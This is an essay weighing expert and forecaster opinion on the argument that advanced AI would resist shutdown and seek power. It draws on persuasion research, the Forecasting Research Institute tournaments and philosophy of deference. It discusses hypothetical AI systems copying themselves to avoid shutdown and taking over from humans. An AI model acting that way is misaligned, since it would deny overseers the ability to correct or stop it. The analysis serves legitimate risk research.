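Petty and Cacioppo tested their arguments beforehand, classing an argument as strong if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts and as weak if the thoughts were mostly unfavourable. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes their main finding true by definition. In a passage quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), he compares the finding to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. If a "strong" argument ever failed to move careful readers, the researchers could say that it had not been strong.

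The objection is serious for anyone using this research to defend the expertise test. A fallacy that fooled most careful readers in the trial would be counted as a strong argument in the experiment. If it then persuaded careful readers there too, the result would look like evidence that careful thought leads people to good arguments.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach* tried to avoid this circularity by applying an independent standard. Two judges assessed the 18 arguments about the exam using a checklist from argumentation theory, which includes questions such as whether there are other plausible explanations for a fact. They gave unfavourable answers to 3 per cent of the questions about the nine strong arguments and 25 per cent of those about the nine weak ones. So the people in the original trials had, on the whole, preferred arguments that were also better by this standard.

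That is reassuring, but the exam arguments were easy to tell apart. One strong argument was that grades had risen by 31 per cent at a university with the exam, compared with 8 per cent at similar universities without it. One weak argument was that the exam would make students more anxious. Nobody needs special knowledge to see which is the better reason for having an exam. Intelligent people have disputed the instrumental argument for years, so its flaws, if it has any, must be much harder to see.

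Some weaknesses may also be harder for readers to see than others. Areni and Lutz, in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (1988), separated how likely an argument makes a consequence seem from how desirable the consequence is. Their participants saw a difference between the strong and weak exam arguments only in desirability. The judges with the checklist found differences in both, which suggests that the participants missed weaknesses in the evidence. This is discouraging for the expertise test. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so the dispute over AI risk is nearly all about likelihood, which ordinary readers seem to judge less well.

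Some recent experiments still choose their arguments by asking people to rate them. *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025) classed an argument in a workplace email as strong if readers in a pilot study rated it above 70 out of 100, and weak if they rated it below 30. In the main experiment, 232 people estimated how likely an employee was to follow a colleague's advice. A strong argument raised their estimates by about 19 points more than a weak one, and a reliable colleague by about 21 points more than an unreliable one. The strong emails cited evidence such as statistics, while the weak ones relied on personal opinion. Favoring arguments that cite such evidence is a sensible rule of thumb for emails at a marketing agency, but it would give the instrumental argument a low rating even if the argument were sound, because nobody has statistics on machines that can outwit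 people.

Other researchers define argument quality without asking readers. In *On being drawn to different types of arguments*, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen used established criteria of sound argumentation. One common criterion is that a reason must do more than repeat the conclusion. "AI systems will resist being switched off because they will want to stay on" fails by that standard, whereas "because they can achieve more of their goals if they stay on" at least offers a reason. The study's 249 participants made more mistakes when an argument's strength conflicted with their own beliefs, for instance when a poor argument supported something they agreed with. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments on political topics in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings more than the arguments' quality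 did.

Neither set of experiments compared novices with specialists in the subject of the arguments. A study of AI risk could make that comparison by planting a flaw. Half of the participants would read the instrumental argument as its defenders state it, and the other half a version in which one step merely repeats the conclusion. If the flaw lowered acceptance more among experts than among novices, that would be direct evidence that expertise helps people detect flaws in this argument. The study would also measure β, the quantity that the model of the expertise test has to assume. However, a planted flaw might be easier to find than a real one.

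### When knowledge drives people apart

Prior beliefs are a bigger problem if knowledgeable people hold to them more firmly. In a 2012 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Dan Kahan and colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on scientific knowledge and numeracy, and asked them how serious a risk climate change was. On average, people with higher scores were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy. But concern rose a little with the scores among people who favoured equality and collective action and fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism, so the two groups disagreed most at the highest scores.

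Applying the expertise test to these figures would have given weak evidence against the danger of climate change, although climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that it is real. The most knowledgeable members of the public still knew much less than the scientists, and their values influenced their answers more than their knowledge did.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found a similar pattern in data from a large American social survey. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, people with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines. They found little sign of this for nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Knowledge seems to go with wider disagreement mainly on issues where people's opinions already show which political or religious group they belong to.

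Kahan's explanation is that people who reason well use that skill to protect their side's beliefs. In a later experiment, Kahan and colleagues gave people a small table of results to interpret. Numerate people did much better than others when the table was about a skin cream, but when the same numbers were about gun control, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. That finding has not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment and found that people did misread unwelcome results, but did not find that numerate people did this more. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically biased reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. Perhaps well-informed people on each side have read different things, and judge new evidence by what they think they already know.

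The survey pattern can mislead the expertise test whichever explanation is right. Imagine that half of all novices and half of all experts trust technology companies, and the other half do not:

| Attitude to technology companies | Novices who accept the instrumental argument | Experts who accept it | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust them | 30% | 15% | −0.89 |
| Distrust them | 30% | 47% | +0.73 |
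| Everyone | 30% | 31% | +0.05 |

Expertise goes with a large change in both camps. This bias depends on expertise and points in opposite directions for different people, so a survey that reported only the bottom row would show almost no trend, and a reader might wrongly infer that expertise makes no difference. Surveying one camp more heavily than the other could produce a trend in either direction.

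Separating the camps could show that the trend depends on something besides the merit of the argument, though not which camp is right. If acceptance moved the same way in both camps, the trend would be better evidence than the same overall trend without the breakdown, because people with opposite sympathies would have moved toward the same conclusion. It is unclear whether opinion on AI risk divides like opinion on climate change or is closer to opinion on nanotechnology. Surveys of researchers could show which, if they included questions about attitudes to the industry alongside those about the arguments.

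### Experts and the order of questions

Experts can be swayed by the wording of a question even when they have no side to defend. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman showed this in 2015 with professional philosophers, who might seem well prepared to resist it. One problem they used was about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. Most people like a plan that is certain to save 200 of them, but dislike the same plan when told that 400 will die. The other was the trolley problem, about whether it is right to kill one person to save several.

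The wording and order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers as much as they affected other academics' answers. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues did no better. Making people pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not help either. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested specialists in ethics for five biases of judgement and found a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases, so training may help a little.

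These influences, like the wording of survey questions, cancel out when novices are compared with experts if they affect both groups equally, as they seem to have done here. But that requires both groups to have met the arguments in the same way. In a study, a novice may read the instrumental argument for the first time, followed by a short objection. An expert in the same study may have first read it ten years earlier in an article that made fun of it, and the experimenter can't undo the effect of that article.

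The philosophers were also responding to dilemmas, which people answer largely by intuition. Philosophers may be much better at finding a missing step in a line of reasoning.

### Trends that reverse

In a 2010 essay, *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*, the writer Scott Alexander described disputes in which beginners and the most sophisticated people agree against everyone in between. In one of his examples, people who have never thought about aid to Africa don't give any, people who have thought about it a little favour giving, and people who have read the criticisms of aid oppose it. Alexander called this last kind of position "meta-contrarian".

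Alexander's essay explains the pattern partly by status. People who have recently become rich buy expensive things to show that they are no longer poor, while people from old wealthy families can dress plainly because nobody will mistake them for poor. Similarly, someone with a little education may adopt a surprising opinion to stand apart from the uneducated, and someone with more education may return to the simple opinion to stand apart from people with only a little. Alexander was explaining why such positions are attractive and did not claim that they are usually right.

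Opinion on AI risk could easily follow this course. A child may think that a machine much cleverer than people would be dangerous, a computing student may dismiss this as science fiction, and a specialist may conclude that the child had a point. In the poll that Grace and colleagues cited, voters who had tried AI were less worried than either AI researchers or voters who had not, which loosely fits a reversal.

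One reader of Alexander's essay suggested a statistical explanation that does not involve status. Suppose novices and moderately educated people make independent random errors around the truth. If their errors are equally large on average, moving from the novices' opinion towards the educated opinion is right 75 per cent of the time. But the truth lies beyond the educated opinion only 25 per cent of the time, because both groups must err on the same side and the novices must err by more, each with a probability of one half. If the novices' errors are typically twice as large, the two figures become 85 and 35 per cent.

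So a trend can be a good reason for novices to move towards the educated opinion but a poor reason for anyone to go past it. Under these assumptions, someone who already agrees with the educated group should move slightly back towards the novices. Another reader doubted that novices' opinions centre on the truth, and thought they more likely centre on whatever comes naturally to people. If a common intuition makes the instrumental argument seem either more or less plausible than it is, the two groups' errors are not independent and the calculation fails.

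Reversals can also happen because people learn the parts of a debate in order. Take LeCun's objection to the instrumental argument, that engineers have no reason to give machines a drive for power, and the reply that the drive would arise anyway. Suppose that 40 per cent of people who know neither the objection nor the reply accept the argument. Among those who know only the objection, 10 per cent accept it, and among those who know both, 50 per cent do. Three groups might then look like this:

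| Group | Know neither | Know only the objection | Know both | Accept the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90% | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| People with some training | 10% | 70% | 20% | 21% |
| Specialists | 0% | 10% | 90% | 46% |

If the reply is correct and the argument is sound, comparing novices with people who have some training is misleading, because acceptance falls by 0.79 in log-odds between those groups. It then rises by 1.16 between people with some training and specialists. If the reply is mistaken but sounds clever, the table would look the same, but the comparisons that include specialists would be misleading instead.

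A single correlation for everyone does not solve the problem, because it depends on how many people from each group take part. With equal numbers in the three groups, a straight line fitted to the results rises by 4.5 percentage points per level of expertise. With 450 novices, 450 people with some training and 100 specialists, it falls by about 3 points per level. Two surveys could therefore report opposite trends even if each group gave the same answers in both. Specialists in AI risk are rare, so a survey that recruits from the whole field will usually resemble the second case.

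Researchers can guard against this by reporting acceptance separately for at least three levels of expertise and asking which objections and replies each person knows. Three levels may still be too few. Thorstad answers the reply by arguing that a system may find power useful without pursuing it at any cost. If most specialists in the table had not considered that point, acceptance could fall again among those who had.

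## What forecasters concluded after long study of the arguments

Most people in the studies so far spent an hour or less on the arguments for AI risk. That is enough time to hear an objection, but seldom enough to work through the replies that follow. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which forecasters had weeks or months to study the risk, wrote down their reasons and argued with people who disagreed.

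### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them, discussed them in teams and revised them.

Accuracy was hard to reward because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say, and they earned higher scores the closer those predictions were. Good written explanations could also win prizes. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) recommends this kind of scoring for questions whose true answers come too late to be useful.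 However, it rewards knowing what other people think, so if a whole group shares a mistake, someone who knows the group well can score highly by predicting that mistake.

Rose Hadshar and the institute give these median estimates for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
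| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', a difference of 2.1 in log-odds. This is larger than any of the trends in the surveys of AI researchers, but it is not a clear result for the expertise test, because the two groups are expert in different things. Selection may also explain part of the difference. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the tournament report as finding that 42 per cent of the specialists across all fields had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

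The superforecasters did not think the risk was negligible. They judged extinction from AI to be about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

People with high reciprocal scores, which measure skill at predicting other people's forecasts, were less worried than others. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088 per cent for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of specialists, only five people, gave 0.24 per cent. This would matter if such people were also better at predicting the distant future, but the evidence for that link covers only short-range forecasts. Superforecasters outscored specialists only because they were better at predicting one another, which is unsurprising in a small community whose members often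 discuss forecasts together.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The two groups hardly moved towards each other, even though the institute paid people for being persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners would. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, especially on questions about a future so distant that they didn't risk being embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

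The first of those findings is weak evidence of bias. The instrumental argument is about systems that can outwit people, so someone who accepted it in 2022 had no reason to expect anything unusual by 2024. The second finding is stronger evidence, because people who overestimate how many others share their worry have probably misjudged how convincing their case is.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the details, and the other team members were "mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that people could discuss such a complicated subject well in comment threads. A third commenter said that 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the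 specialists who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which would have raised their estimates. So although the tournament lasted months, many participants probably spent only a few hours on AI.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a second project, with fewer people and covering only AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

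The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how AI could transform this century, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

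Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
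| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 5.8 to 5.3 in log-odds, and even that overstates the effect of the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited governments' early response to GPT-4, which had just come out. Only one cited a point about the argument itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one increase that corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

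Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause, because each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case did have at least one gap, which a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed. It left out a point from the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission is important because one of the sceptics' main objections was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, so each side thought the other was relying on a long chain of events.

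### What the disagreement was about

The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be very hard, since some people live in remote places, and that 2100 was too soon. A person could accept both the alignment argument and the instrumental argument and still give a low estimate for these reasons.

When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1 per cent and the concerned group's was 32 per cent. The gap was 3.8 in log-odds, compared with 5.3 for extinction, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains some of the disagreement but not most of it.

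Differences over timing explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30 per cent, close to the concerned group's 40 per cent. These outcomes included misuse by people and a severe fall in well-being, so the similar estimates do not amount to agreement about the arguments.

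The institute also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Here are five of them, with median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
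|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows much faster | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

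The event in the top row comes closest to testing the instrumental argument, and it was among the best cruxes the project found. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether it occurs would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but expected to worry more if someone demonstrated dangerous behaviour in a real system. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a demonstration of a sort, though it did not show resistance to shutdown. The institute could ask the sceptics whether the attack changed their estimates.

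Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' disagreements on these questions rested on different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the history of large mammals, many of which died out after a more intelligent species arrived. In two months of discussion, neither side found a way to show that the other had picked the wrong comparison.

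### Should other people trust the argument less?

The institute posted its summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. A superforecaster who had taken part in the 2022 tournament argued there that people should start out doubting long, complicated arguments about the future, because they are usually wrong. A good argument should still persuade careful readers who have no particular reason to resist it. Such readers had spent many hours on the case for AI catastrophe and still thought it weak, so in the superforecaster's view others should trust it less.

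The commenter thought that even a risk of about 1 in 1,000, the sceptics' figure, would justify more spending on safety, but did not claim that the figure was correct. The commenter also thought the two sides' biases were unequal, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent. The commenter acknowledged that the inference is less clear if judging the argument takes scientific or mathematical knowledge that the forecasters lack.

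A participant in the project objected that the institute had chosen these people for their scepticism. The commenter replied that superforecasters in the earlier tournament, whom nobody had chosen for their opinions, had not moved much either. That goes a little way towards answering the objection, but the tournament gave people less time for AI. The institute's selection also excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded, so a superforecaster whose estimate had risen from 0.5 to 5 per cent in 2022 could not have joined the sceptical group in 2023. The second project therefore tested whether more discussion would persuade people who had remained sceptical after some discussion already.

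One of the two specialists in the sceptical group thought the result was still informative, because the sceptics could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. This is right, and a likelihood ratio shows roughly how informative the result is. Suppose that sceptics like these would keep their estimates unchanged 90 per cent of the time if the argument were unsound and 60 per cent of the time if it were sound. The result is then 1.5 times as likely if the argument is unsound, and a listener who thought the argument 20 per cent likely to be sound should lower that to 14 per cent. If people picked for their scepticism are stubborn regardless of an argument's merits, the figures might be 95 and 80 per cent, and the listener should go down only to 17 per cent. These percentages are guesses, but the difference between them would have to be much larger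 to make the result decisive.

If failing to persuade careful opponents counts against an argument, it counts against the sceptics' case as well as the concerned group's. The concerned participants discussed the risk with sceptics for eight weeks, and most of those who became less worried did not attribute this to the sceptics' objections. The commenter can reply that the concerned group had more reason to resist persuasion, but then the inference depends on a judgement about bias, on which the two sides would disagree.

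Another reader thought that the concerned group relied on complicated arguments only because of the position it was defending. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a sceptic can point to the past, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why. The commenter agreed, but said that needing a complicated explanation still counts against a prediction. People also disagree about how complicated the explanation has to be. Carlsmith's version has six steps, but the commenter was more moved by the shorter idea that creating agents more powerful than ourselves could end with them in charge.

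The 11 sceptics' low estimates may also rest partly on one another, because the question they found most informative about the risk was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds. For the concerned group, the most informative question with an answer due by 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign that important new evidence has appeared, which is sensible.

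The qualification about technical knowledge applies only to some parts of the argument. A superforecaster needs no background in machine learning to see whether having a goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, but judging how likely training is to produce dangerous goals, or how soon, requires technical knowledge. On a question about the price of computing power, one sceptic admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". The two specialists in the group were also sceptical, though they presumably knew more.

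Skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates of AI risk. A commenter on the tournament named several with excellent recent records, including the Samotsvety forecasting group, who gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* tentatively suggests that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology. The commenter conceded that the sample was small and that these forecasters might belong to the same community.

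### How their forecasts have turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts show whether the specialists' technical knowledge was worth anything. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities that each group gave to what AI actually achieved:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
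| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results are far from independent, because all of them followed from language models improving faster than either group expected. Anyone who foresaw that would have done well on every row. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but counting the results as one surprise gives a ratio of somewhere between 2 and 4, which is modest evidence that the specialists understood the technology better.

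The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks specialists, superforecasters and the public for forecasts about AI. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and most forecasts were lower. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23 per cent for the end of 2026 was well above all three groups' averages, but AI reached 53 per cent a year early. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. This fits Todd's overall ranking, which puts superforecasters behind AI experts.

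One group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The same respondents were 13 points too low on a computer-use test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly has held up much better for the economy than for the technology.

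### From progress to catastrophe

If superforecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve, perhaps they misjudged the danger for the same reason. Answers to a survey after the tournament make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement this could explain. Hadshar and the institute report medians for 78 superforecasters and just over 20 specialists:

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Gap in log-odds |
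|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 2.2 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 1.8 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 0.9 |

Assuming that AGI was coming more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimates of the risk, but it raised the specialists' estimates too, so it closed only about a sixth of the gap. Extending the forecasts by a century closed much more, which fits the later finding that the two sides disagree about how quickly things could go wrong. The wording of the questions differed slightly, and superforecasters might consider AGI by 2030 more dangerous than AGI by 2070, so faster progress could close more of the gap than these figures suggest.

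The specialists may also have been right about AI without any special insight, simply because people who work on a technology expect a lot from it. That would be no reason to trust their forecasts of catastrophe. The same habit would explain the tournament's results on climate technology, where specialists also expected faster change than superforecasters did but were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The specialists expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

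The adversarial collaboration's question about new mathematical problems is another reason not to treat accuracy about AI progress as accuracy about danger. The sceptics gave AI a 20 per cent chance of solving such problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure. If the open problems that AI has solved since then meet the question's conditions, the sceptics made the better forecast. Yet that result would barely change either side's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and it would make the concerned group slightly less worried.

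More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9 per cent. If he has, that would be further evidence that the specialists foresaw the pace of progress better. The forecasts of catastrophe will provide almost no evidence about which group forecast better if no catastrophe occurs. Superforecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.01 per cent and specialists at 0.35 per cent, so reaching 2030 without such a catastrophe would lower the odds in favour of the specialists' estimate by only about a third of 1 per cent.

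## How far a listener should defer to experts

A listener who knows how opinion of an argument shifts with expertise can usually read the argument too. The superforecaster wanted people to trust the case for AI catastrophe less, because careful readers had remained unpersuaded. That would mean giving weight to other people's judgement even after assessing the argument themselves. Philosophers have studied when this is reasonable, often by asking how a novice should choose between experts who disagree.

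### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts without becoming an expert:

1. the arguments each expert gives
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the two by people who can judge their expertise, including formal qualifications
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their records on earlier questions

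A novice who can't check an expert's premises can still see whether the expert answers objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first knows more, though quick and polished replies may only reflect practice at debating. On AI risk, this evidence does not yet favour either side. Defenders of the instrumental argument have a reply to LeCun's objection, Thorstad has an answer to that reply, and a novice who stops reading at any point may think that the last writer they read has won.

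Agreement from other experts adds evidence only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he assumes creationists depend more on a few leaders. In the debate over AI risk, both those who are worried and those who are not have leading figures whom many others have read.

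Qualifications do not separate the two sides, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share the same award.

To show how interests can affect experts' conclusions, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for studies funded by drug companies. The difference is 2.5 in log-odds, five times the effect of expertise in the earlier worked example. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs. In the debate over AI risk, experts on both sides have careers and money at stake, so a novice has to judge which side these interests affect more.

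Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore recognise a good astronomer without learning astronomy. Forecasts of AI progress have become checkable in this way, and the results of the 2022 tournament favoured the AI specialists. But nobody can yet check what a system able to outwit people would do if someone tried to switch it off. Goldman adds that proven experts can vouch for the people they train, but this does not help if nobody has a proven record.

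### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that when a novice finds someone she considers more reliable than herself, that authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The novice still remembers her own reasons but stops weighing them, as a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, without considering how late she is.

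The main argument for replacement, which Zagzebski takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is that it makes the novice more accurate. Suppose the novice is right about 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the expert about 80 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44 per cent of questions, and the expert will be right in 73 per cent of those. If the novice always follows the expert, she will be right 80 per cent of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements, her accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

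In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) describes experiments that Zagzebski uses to support deferring to experts. When a light is green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People bet on green about 75 per cent of the time and are right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

These examples only count against weighing evidence badly. A novice who knew both accuracy figures and used them correctly would also follow the expert in every disagreement. She would be right as often as a novice who discarded her own opinion, and would better know how confident to be. When she and the expert agree, the answer has an 86 per cent chance of being right, and when they disagree, the expert's answer has a 73 per cent chance. The novice who discarded her own opinion would have to say 80 per cent in both cases. *Epistemic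 Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) makes a related objection, that replacement gives poor results when the novice and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons.

Lackey has two other objections. Zagzebski allows people to treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that doing so will give them beliefs that survive their own reflection. But a woman who grew up among white supremacists could make that judgement about her community's leaders, because they taught her the beliefs she reflects with. Replacement also leaves people unable to reject an authority's outrageous claims. If a churchgoer takes her pastor as an authority on morals and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, she has to set aside everything she knows to the contrary.

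Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose opinions a listener considers along with other evidence. *To preempt or not to preempt* concludes that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together.

Replacement tells people to adopt an authority's belief, so a novice's view of AI risk depends almost entirely on which authority she chooses. If she chooses Hinton she becomes alarmed, and if she chooses LeCun she does not. A novice who weighs opinions can give some credence to both men's views and stay unsure. She can also consider how opinion changes with expertise. Replacement can't make use of such a trend, because a trend is a difference between groups of people and not a belief she could adopt.

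A machine learning researcher might find the instrumental argument weak because none of the systems she trains seems to have a stable goal. If she judges that specialists in AI risk are more reliable than she is about this argument, replacement requires her to set her objection aside, even though it concerns training, the part of the subject she knows best. If she weighs the evidence instead, she can keep it. For example, if she started at 50 per cent and thinks she would be four times as likely to find such an objection if the argument were unsound, she falls to 20 per cent. If she then learns that acceptance rises with familiarity with the arguments, and thinks this is twice as likely if the argument is sound, she rises to 33 per cent.

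Whether 2 is the right figure depends on what the specialists know about her objection. If they have considered it and still accept the argument, the objection may well have an answer. If they have never come across it, their acceptance is no evidence that it fails. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, warns that most people who think they have a new objection are wrong, often because the experts already know it and think it too weak to discuss. He suggests testing the objection by publishing it and seeing how many experts change their minds.

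### Counting the same reason twice

A listener who weighs expert opinion alongside the arguments may count the same argument twice. Suppose that the instrumental argument, if sound, justifies raising the chance of catastrophe from 2 to 10 per cent. A listener reads it, accepts it and moves to 10 per cent. She then hears that experts also say 10 per cent, because of the same argument. If she treats their opinion as a second reason of equal strength, she will end up at 38 per cent, although neither she nor the experts have evidence for such a high figure. The experts' agreement can reassure her that she hasn't missed a flaw, but it doesn't justify going above 10 per cent, because she has already given the argument its full weight.

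A listener can make the same mistake when counting experts. Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. If experts X and Y both accept a claim, the ratio for the two opinions together is

[P(X accepts, if true) ÷ P(X accepts, if false)] × [P(Y accepts, given that X does, if true) ÷ P(Y accepts, given that X does, if false)]

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. This is true even if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases.

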